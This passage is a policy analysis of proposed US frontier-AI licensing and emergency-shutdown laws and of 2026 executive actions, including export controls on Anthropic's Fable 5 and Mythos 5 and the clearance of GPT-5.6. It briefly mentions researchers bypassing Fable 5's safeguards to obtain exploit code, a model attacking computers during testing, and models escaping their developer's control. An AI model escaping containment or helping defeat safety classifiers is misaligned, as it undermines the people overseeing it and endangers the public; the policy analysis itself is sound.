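The center published a second version, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, on April 29, 2025. In a funding appeal that year, Green-Lowe described it as a more "Republican-friendly" scheme that relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. The bill would exempt developers that spent less than $1 billion on training, as well as narrow systems with limited uses. It also reduced the scope of the AI chip registry, requiring reports only from wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialized chips in a quarter. Chilson had objected that the first draft would make it a crime to give away a single covered chip without filling in a form.

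Before deploying a frontier system, a developer would need an independent auditor to certify that its safeguards were sufficient to prevent a catastrophe. A small Frontier AI Administration would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit (Center for AI Policy, 2025). It could block deployment if it found the audit unsatisfactory. Green-Lowe argued that this would give auditors more leverage. Companies that hired evaluators voluntarily often gave them only a preliminary version of the model and little time, and the evaluators could not insist on more.

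This is still a license in the strict sense, but the announcement mentions only deployment permits, not the earlier ones for hardware, training and weights. The new security standards for data centers or the emergency powers would therefore have to cover a model that became dangerous during training. The $1 billion exemption creates another gap, because a developer that found a cheaper way to build an equally capable model would need no permit. The administrator could update the draft's technical thresholds by regulation, which would help with those based on computing power.

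The announcement promises specific procedures for government intervention in an emergency and compensation for innocent parties, but it does not mention revoking a permit. Compensation could make suspension easier to use. An official has less reason to hesitate if a blameless company will be paid for its losses, and the company has less reason to fight the order in court.

No member of Congress appears to have introduced either version. When the first came out, Politico Pro reported that it had no sponsors, according to *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. The center offered the second as a template that congressional offices could copy from freely without giving credit. In *Model Legislation* (2025), it acknowledged that the draft was "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was discussing. Green-Lowe wrote that three offices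 had accepted the center's edits to their bills, though he did not name them and none of those bills passed. By then the center was running out of money, and he warned that it would have to close within 30 days unless donors came forward.

### Other plans and their triggers

Several other groups have proposed federal or national licensing in less legal detail. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, discussed a license for deploying frontier models and possibly another for developing them. A developer would keep its deployment license only as long as it showed that it complied with safety standards. For routine use, noncompliance is a better trigger for withdrawing a license than an emergency, because officials do not have to prove that disaster is near. The paper's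 other main suggestion was a supervisory authority that could enforce standards without licensing anyone. The paper said that licensing was justified only for the most dangerous AI activities and might be excessive for the models of 2023. It did not set out a procedure for withdrawing a license.

In March 2024, Gladstone AI, a small company that advises on AI risks, published a 284-page action plan it had written for the State Department. The plan recommended a new agency with licensing powers and a limit on computing power above which training a model would be illegal. The limit would work differently from a permit, since no official would have to decide whether a particular model was dangerous enough to stop. Below the limit, developers of frontier models would need the agency's permission. The Center for AI Policy's draft came out on the same day, and the center wrote in *Responsible Advanced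 AI Act* (2024) that it corresponded to the fourth part of Gladstone's plan, on legislation. The draft is thus the best guide to how permission might end under such a scheme, although the center did not agree with everything in the plan.

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against developing superintelligence, also combines a ban with licensing. Under its plan *A Narrow Path* (2024), governments would prohibit superintelligence for 20 years and license powerful systems that fall short of it. The main difficulty would be classifying a system before it exists. The Center for AI Policy postponed the same problem by giving its proposed agency a year to define the top tier.

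In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that had endorsed the Romney group's bill, proposed binding standards, inspections and emergency orders instead of a license. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would cover developers that had started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a safety framework, and the government would set minimum standards for its contents. Government examiners would test the models and inspect the companies' practices, much as the Federal Reserve keeps permanent teams of supervisors at the largest banks. Accredited private verifiers might later take over some of this work, but only the government could judge whether a framework was adequate or impose penalties.

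ARI's emergency order could halt a model's development, internal use, or public release. It could also require particular safeguards or recall a model already in service. Only senior officials in offices named by the statute could issue one. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government filed in time, the order would stay in force while the court considered it, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a period that ARI left for Congress to set. To uphold the order, the court would need "substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm".

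This is a much tighter limit than the Center for AI Policy's emergency powers, which could last for months before anyone outside the executive branch had to agree. ARI's proposal also covers a case that the Romney group's bill missed, in which someone discovers the danger after a lawful release. And because ARI counts internal use as deployment, officials could act against a model that attacked other computers while its developer was still testing it. But the high standard of proof could make it hard to act against a model that might help make a pathogen. The evidence may be a few worrying test results, and a judge could find that they don't show imminent harm.

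ARI does have a milder trigger, though it describes it in only a few sentences. Developers would have to state in their own frameworks when they would stop developing or deploying a model. If the adequacy of a safeguard was disputed, the developer should halt until the dispute was resolved. Read literally, this provision could let an examiner who questioned a safeguard stop a model for as long as the dispute lasted, without proving any danger. That would be a stronger power than many licensing agencies have. A bill based on the plan would need to specify who may raise such a dispute, who settles it and by when.

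## Government approval of releases without a licensing law, 2026

By August 2026, when ARI published its plan, federal officials had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market and delayed the general release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, although Congress had passed no new law. ARI complained that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Only two episodes were known, so "regularly" was an exaggeration, but the administration had not made its criteria public.

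### From Mythos to the June order

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company kept it from wide release. Until then, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the administration had mostly dismissed national security risks from AI and tried to override state safety laws. After the announcement, senior officials considered mandatory licensing before release, similar to drug approval.

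The final executive order was milder than a draft from May, after weeks of infighting over how mandatory a testing program should be. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with others, while some in the industry wanted 14. The final order allows up to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

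President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, and the Federal Register published it on June 5 as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies until August 1 to develop classified benchmarks for cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Through the framework, developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government early access, and help choose "trusted partners" to use the model before everyone else.

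The 30 days in the order come before the developer releases the model to the other trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order does not limit how long the public might wait after those partners receive the model.

Section 3(c), which disclaims mandatory licensing, prevents officials from using section 3 as authority to require a license, but not from requiring one under another law. Section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing powers. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue based on the disclaimer alone.

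### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It put Fable 5 on general sale with strong cybersecurity safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to selected partners for defensive work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

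At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the same kind Nvidia had received in 2022. The letter required Anthropic to get an individual license to export either model or let any foreign national use it. This requirement applied worldwide and covered the company's own foreign employees in the United States. It would last "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

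Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a license when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

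News reports differed on whether Lutnick had given a reason. Bloomberg, whose story News Times carried, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters reported that he cited the risk of diversion to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Both could be right if he stated the finding that the regulation requires but not the facts behind it. Anthropic also complained, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had received no specific details.

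Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although Lutnick had not told it to stop serving Americans. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says it had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic left its older models running.

The controls followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls,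 which is a complaint about the company's conduct rather than a finding about foreign spies (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, he said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he said such assessments were CAISI's job. He confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review and said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licenses but do not have to approve an "is informed" letter, so imposing the license requirement involved fewer agencies than granting a license under it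 would have.

### How Commerce lifted the controls

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the letter arrived. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to the organizations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees. Fable 5, the version meant for the general public, stayed under the controls. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

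The annex worked much like a restricted tier in the Romney group's 2024 framework. Lutnick also reserved the power to revoke the permission, which avoided the *Seatrain* problem, at least formally.

He withdrew the controls altogether on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access to both models on July 1. In return, Anthropic had committed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. According to Spencer Fane, the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

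Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in more than 99 percent of cases the classifier blocked the technique that Amazon had reported, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and considered them "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is hard to see what in CAISI's assessment justified taking the model away. The center might have reached that view only after June 12, or the department might have worried about the underlying model regardless of its safeguards. Outsiders can't tell because the government has not published the assessment.

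The directive's legal basis was doubtful. Anthropic's customers use its models remotely, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power to control remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the bureau lacked it. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to require a license for every foreigner. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory authority.

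### The clearance of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' source said officials had intervened because the model's capabilities were "Mythos-like". Lutnick spoke to Sam Altman on June 24 and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

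On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that OpenAI limited the launch at the government's request and did not think that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". It also reports that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, had not crossed OpenAI's critical threshold for cyber capability.

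CAISI tested the models further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the company released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the limited launch. A White House official rejected the source's description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases belonged entirely to the companies. But OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leadership, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

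### The unpublished framework

On August 3, the White House announced that it had completed the voluntary framework on time. The next day it reviewed the document with AI companies, which agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The public did not learn which models the framework covered, what its thresholds were, or who the trusted partners were.

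Some of the contents leaked to Axios, whose sources said that a covered model had to be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. "State-of-the-art" was not clearly defined, and open-weight models were exempt (Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026)). The exemption is convenient for open developers but hard to justify on safety grounds, because open releases are the only kind that officials can't reverse.

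高 (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the White House had not given any one official or department full responsibility. Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross led the work together. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators had asked the White House for its evaluation criteria and questioned the basis for the controls on Anthropic.

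The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, although officials had already used it to review OpenAI's Astra. A further voluntary accord followed late that month. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the SI Force, a White House body, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. It mentions no penalty for missing the deadline and no law that would support one. It describes Senator Adam Schiff's new MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, as in effect formalizing what the administration was already doing.

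### Is it a license?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, made the fullest case that the administration's actions amount to licensing. In its paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argued that no single step was licensing but that together they were. He wrote that the administration was deciding what standards models had to meet, who could use them early and when the public could have them. In his view, the framework was "voluntary" in name only, because every other developer could see from the export controls what might happen if it refused a request.

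Conner accepted that the controls on Anthropic might have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them too. He worried mainly that an administration with secret rules could abuse them. It could give one party's national committee early access to a model and deny it to the other's, or hold back a release while allowing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. He also pointed out that the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February over the company's designation as a supply-chain risk.

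The administration bases its answer on section 3(c) and on the companies' formal freedom to refuse. The White House promised to work "hand-in-hand" with industry in its fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). OpenAI also called its own arrangement voluntary.

The answer differs between the episodes, as a comparison with the usual features of a license shows.

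| Feature | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to ask | Yes, before giving any foreign national access | No | No |
| Published criteria | No | No | No |
| Recorded decision | Letters to the company | None made public | None made public |
| Appeal | None in the letter lifting the controls; a customer sued | None known | None known |

The license requirement for Fable 5 was more than de facto. From June 12 to June 30, Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it gave foreigners access without a license. In a June 18 letter, members of the House described this as "a license requirement on the public distribution" of a model (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The White House official's statement that no permission is required was right about GPT-5.6, but it would have been wrong about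 Fable a few weeks earlier. Conner called the controls a "stark contradiction" of the executive order. They did contradict it politically, but Lutnick relied on a 2018 statute rather than section 3 of the order, so the order's disclaimer did not legally prevent them.

OpenAI had no legal duty to ask for approval, and it could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26 without breaking any law that officials cited. But it risked receiving a letter like Anthropic's. Kessler made the threat nearly explicit when Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. He said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

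Conner was certain that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. It probably had, but Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before June 12, so fear of export controls can't explain all of its cooperation. No developer has tested the threat by refusing.

The best evidence for Conner's view is that OpenAI waited for an answer from officials instead of treating their silence as permission. If the testing had continued through July, GPT-5.6 would presumably have stayed limited to its few approved customers, as it would have under a licensing law. The government had only a legally doubtful power to prohibit, but the threat of its use led OpenAI to wait for approval as a license applicant would.

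The arrangement lacks the protection that applicants normally get. The White House denied making the decision, which would have made it difficult for OpenAI to appeal. There is good reason to keep the benchmarks secret, because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. Those risks are a much weaker reason to hide which companies the rules cover, how long a review may last, or who makes the decision.

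Anthropic's experience also shows how little protection an informal approval gives. If Reuters' source was right, the government approved Fable 5 and then forced it off the market three days after its release. Anthropic had no license on June 12, so it could not claim the warning and chance to comply that section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act gives license holders. If Anthropic had held an ordinary license, the department might well have relied on the safety exception, but it would have had to defend that choice.

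### What a statute would add

The June episode showed that the executive branch can get a frontier model off the market within hours, without a licensing statute, if the developer runs the model on its own servers and obeys. By comparison, revoking a license under the Graham-Warren bill could take almost two years.

But Lutnick's letter took Fable 5 away from Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them from foreigners. A developer that checked passports could have kept serving US citizens, even those planning to attack a power grid. The finding was also narrow, because Section 744.22(b) concerns foreign military intelligence. It would fit poorly if the danger were an American extremist using a model to make a pathogen, or a model acting on its own inside its developer's computers. The department might find other grounds. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic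 “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department also sends such letters over exports that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Even on those grounds, it would be controlling exports rather than the model's use within the United States.

A statute could give officials power over the model itself, based on a finding about the danger it poses, and state whether that power covers remote access and the developer's internal use. It could also set a deadline for officials to justify their decision. If ARI's emergency procedure had been law, the June 12 order would have lapsed at 5:21 p.m. on Monday, June 15, unless the government had gone to court, where a judge would have applied ARI's high standard of proof. The government might have lost, given Anthropic's claim that its weakest models could write the same exploit, and Fable 5 could have been available again within days.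 Whether that would have been a good result depends on the assessment, which nobody outside the government has seen.

Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Bullock writes that even if the controls were justified, the government had to improvise a response from powers that Congress had not designed for AI, with no due process for the company. His argument does not depend on distrust of this administration. Anthropic lost 18 days of sales but still said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process.

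Kessler was more skeptical of new rules and told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". In June, Lutnick had the flexibility to restore Mythos 5 to selected organizations before he lifted the controls on Fable. A rigid statute might have forced him to choose between a full ban and no ban, but Congress could preserve that discretion by allowing partial orders.

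A law could also specify how a suspension ends. Anthropic got its models back through private talks, in return for commitments whose full terms remain undisclosed. Another developer in the same position would not know what to fix or promise, and its customers would know even less. Spencer Fane observed that businesses that relied on Fable had no notice of the controls and no say in the settlement, and advised them to cover government shutdowns of AI models in their contracts.

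## Bills of 2026 that would let the government stop a model without licensing it

On July 23, 2026, three weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5, members of the House introduced two bills that would give officials explicit power to shut down a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act would give that power to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act to the Department of Homeland Security. In December, three other members published a draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would also let the Secretary of Commerce block a model before release but, like the two July bills, would not license developers.

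### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. The draft would have required large developers to publish and follow plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits (Trahan's office, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). It would have applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and CAISI would have licensed the auditors (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

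Most of the dispute was over state law. The draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though states could still have regulated how people use them, Roll Call (2026) reported. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter". Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its effect on state laws.

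Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan rewrote the draft and, with two more members from each party, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The new version would override only state requirements on catastrophic risk. According to Trahan's office, this change won over Public Knowledge, a technology policy group that had objected to the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation was less satisfied, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) indicates.

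### Three tiers of developers

The July bill sorts developers into tiers by computing power, revenue and spending. It counts revenue and spending over the previous 36 months and includes those of affiliated companies. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
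| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

Under the bill, a laboratory that had spent $20 billion on research but had nothing to sell would stay in the lowest tier and would not need a safety framework. The bill would also create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the thresholds by regulation, but lowering them would take another act of Congress. Altman and MIRI had both expected that the compute threshold would need to be lowered as training became more efficient.

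The registration duty in section 4(k) looks the most like a license. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a yearly statement of its owners, offices and contact people and paying a fee. But the Under Secretary cannot reject a complete statement or cancel one. The penalty is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI. The Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the duty, but the company could comply by filing the statement and paying the fee, however dangerous its model was.

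The duty to follow a safety framework could stop a release more effectively. The framework has to explain how the developer uses its test results to decide whether to deploy a model. If a company promised never to release a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and then released one, the Attorney General could seek an injunction and up to $1 million a day without having to prove an emergency. However, the company writes its own promises, and the Under Secretary's regulations would set only minimum requirements for them.

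### A license for the verifiers

The bill's licensing scheme applies to independent verification organizations, private bodies that would check the safety measures of very large developers. Nobody could act as one without a license from the Under Secretary, who would first have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and had an adequate plan for assessing models. The bill also sets grounds for revoking a license.

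The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license on any of six findings, including that its plan was misleading, that it had lost its independence, or that new technology had made its methods obsolete. A verifier would also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Because the FRONTIER Act provides for revoking verifiers' licenses but not for canceling developers' registrations, a court could infer, as in *Seatrain*, that the Act gives no power to cancel registrations.

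A verifier would assess whether the expected benefits of a developer's models outweigh their catastrophic risks. It would report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it was doing about the recommendations, and the verifier would have seven days to judge whether that was enough. Section 5 does not require the developer to carry out the recommendations, so a developer that received a bad report could probably keep selling its model. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but this may refer only to correction by the verifier.

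A developer whose verifier lost its license would need to hire another. The bill sets no grace period, so the developer might owe fines until it did, but its models could stay on the market.

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an article in the Washington Examiner, defends the choice of private verifiers over a better-funded CAISI. It argues that nobody yet knows how to tell when a model has been tested enough, and that the small independent groups doing the best work, such as METR and Apollo Research, depend on whatever access companies grant them. A legal requirement, it says, would guarantee them access and draw money into the field. But each developer chooses its own verifier, which gives verifiers a commercial reason to be lenient. The bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, so fear of losing their license would have to be their main reason to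 stay honest.

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and existing companies would have up to a year after the first suitable verifier was licensed to hire one. Some companies might not have a verifier until 18 months after enactment, or later if licensing went slowly.

### When the Secretary could stop a model

Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model if the Secretary finds that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power covers developers in all three tiers. The Secretary must put the finding and the facts behind it in writing, and must consult the Under Secretary but may overrule them.

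A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make or release a biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

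The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk must be present or impending, but the disaster itself could be years away. On this reading, a model already on sale that could guide someone through making a nerve agent would qualify even if nobody had yet tried to make one. That is much easier to prove than the "present or imminent severe harm" in ARI's plan. A developer would reply that Congress must have meant something by "imminent", and a court might agree, particularly since section 5 treats inadequate safeguards and imminent catastrophic risk as different things.

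It is unclear how the section would have applied to the events of summer 2026. In June, Anthropic argued that weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. The bill excludes information that is publicly accessible from a source "other than a foundation model", so Anthropic could not use a rival chatbot's answers to claim that exclusion. But the weapons clause covers only assistance that is "not publicly available", and Anthropic could argue that help from a chatbot sold to the public is publicly available. The drafters should have specified which provision prevails.

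Section 8 might not have let the Secretary respond to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July. It covers internal use, so the Secretary could have acted against a model that was still in testing, but a break-in at one company might not show a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, responded to the attack by seeking to add language on containment, meaning measures to keep a model inside its testing environment. He also pushed for the committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

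An order could be partial. The Secretary could restrict a model only for certain users, as Lutnick did with Mythos 5 in late June, only for certain purposes or channels of access, or only while a particular safeguard was missing.

### From provisional order to court

The Secretary could stop a model before completing the written finding by issuing a provisional order, which would require only a "preliminary determination" of imminent catastrophic risk and take effect as soon as the developer received it. The developer would normally get notice first, with a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. The Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why the risk left no time for it, but would then have to promptly offer the developer a chance to fix the problem afterward. These requirements would give developers without a license a protection much like the one that section 558(c)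 of the Administrative Procedure Act gives license holders.

If the Secretary served an order on March 1, 2027, and both sides used all their time, the case would go like this:

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The provisional order takes effect |
| March 11 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| April 10 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| April 14 | The Secretary issues a final order, a day before the provisional one lapses |
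| July 13 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it |
| October 11 | The first renewal lapses |

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. It lapses sooner if the Secretary decides the hearing and seven days pass without a final order replacing it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary may renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding about the facts at that time.

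If the Secretary did not decide the hearing by April 15, the provisional order would lapse and no final order could follow. The Secretary also could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer all the information behind it. But the Secretary also decides the case, or picks the officer who hears it. No court can review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, a court might never review the evidence for it. The June controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. Under section 8, the Secretary could have kept Fable 5 off the market for that long, or until July 27, without any court examining the evidence. ARI's plan would have required the government to go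 to court within 72 hours.

After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The court can overturn the order if it is "arbitrary, capricious" or unlawful, a test that gives officials considerable room for judgment.

Developers would still be better off in some ways than Anthropic was in June. Each order would have to set out the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. A developer could apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones.

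Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to 10 years in prison. An order also covers modified versions of the model and, unless it says otherwise, later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. The power is much weaker over models with open weights, because an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. Someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the model would probably be free to keep running it.

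### One power in place of all others

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over a restriction imposed any other way. The clause covers actions with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, so it might apply to informal pressure such as the White House's request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6. However, a developer that feared officials enough to comply might not want to sue them.

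The clause might not have prevented Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. The clause covers actions taken at least "in substantial part" because of imminent catastrophic risk, but the export rule he relied on concerns diversion to foreign military intelligence. Commerce could have argued that it was addressing a different danger.

Making a new power exclusive can also weaken the government if that power is narrow. On October 16, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, its threshold was 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and Commerce would in effect have been the only agency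 able to stop a model. Hashim thought the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but section 8 of that act has a similar threshold and also puts Commerce alone in charge of such cases. After an angry reaction from safety advocates, Anthropic said within days that it would revise its draft (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

### The revised FRONTIER Act

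In September the July bill was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By early December Trahan had produced a revised version. Hashim and colleagues reported that this version still relied on independent verification organizations and gave the government power to block dangerous models. They called it the least prescriptive of three new frontier AI bills because it had no binding federal safety standards.

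The main reported change was that the revision no longer overrides stronger state laws. The July text would have barred states from requiring a developer to obtain certification, registration or any other approval before release if the requirement concerned catastrophic risk. It would thus have stopped states from licensing frontier models on those grounds, and it would not have created a federal license. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the kind of statute the July clause targeted. Obernolte, the Republican who had led the original, had not formally joined the new bill, but Trahan said she was still talking to him.

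### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A company that ignored an order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, twice the maximum in the FRONTIER Act.

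Companies would also have to maintain a working kill switch for their most powerful models, or pay up to $2 million a day. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act depends on a developer being able to obey an order, which is reasonable to assume for a chatbot on the company's own servers but less so for a model that has escaped a test and is running on someone else's. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, said no existing law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that escapes human control.

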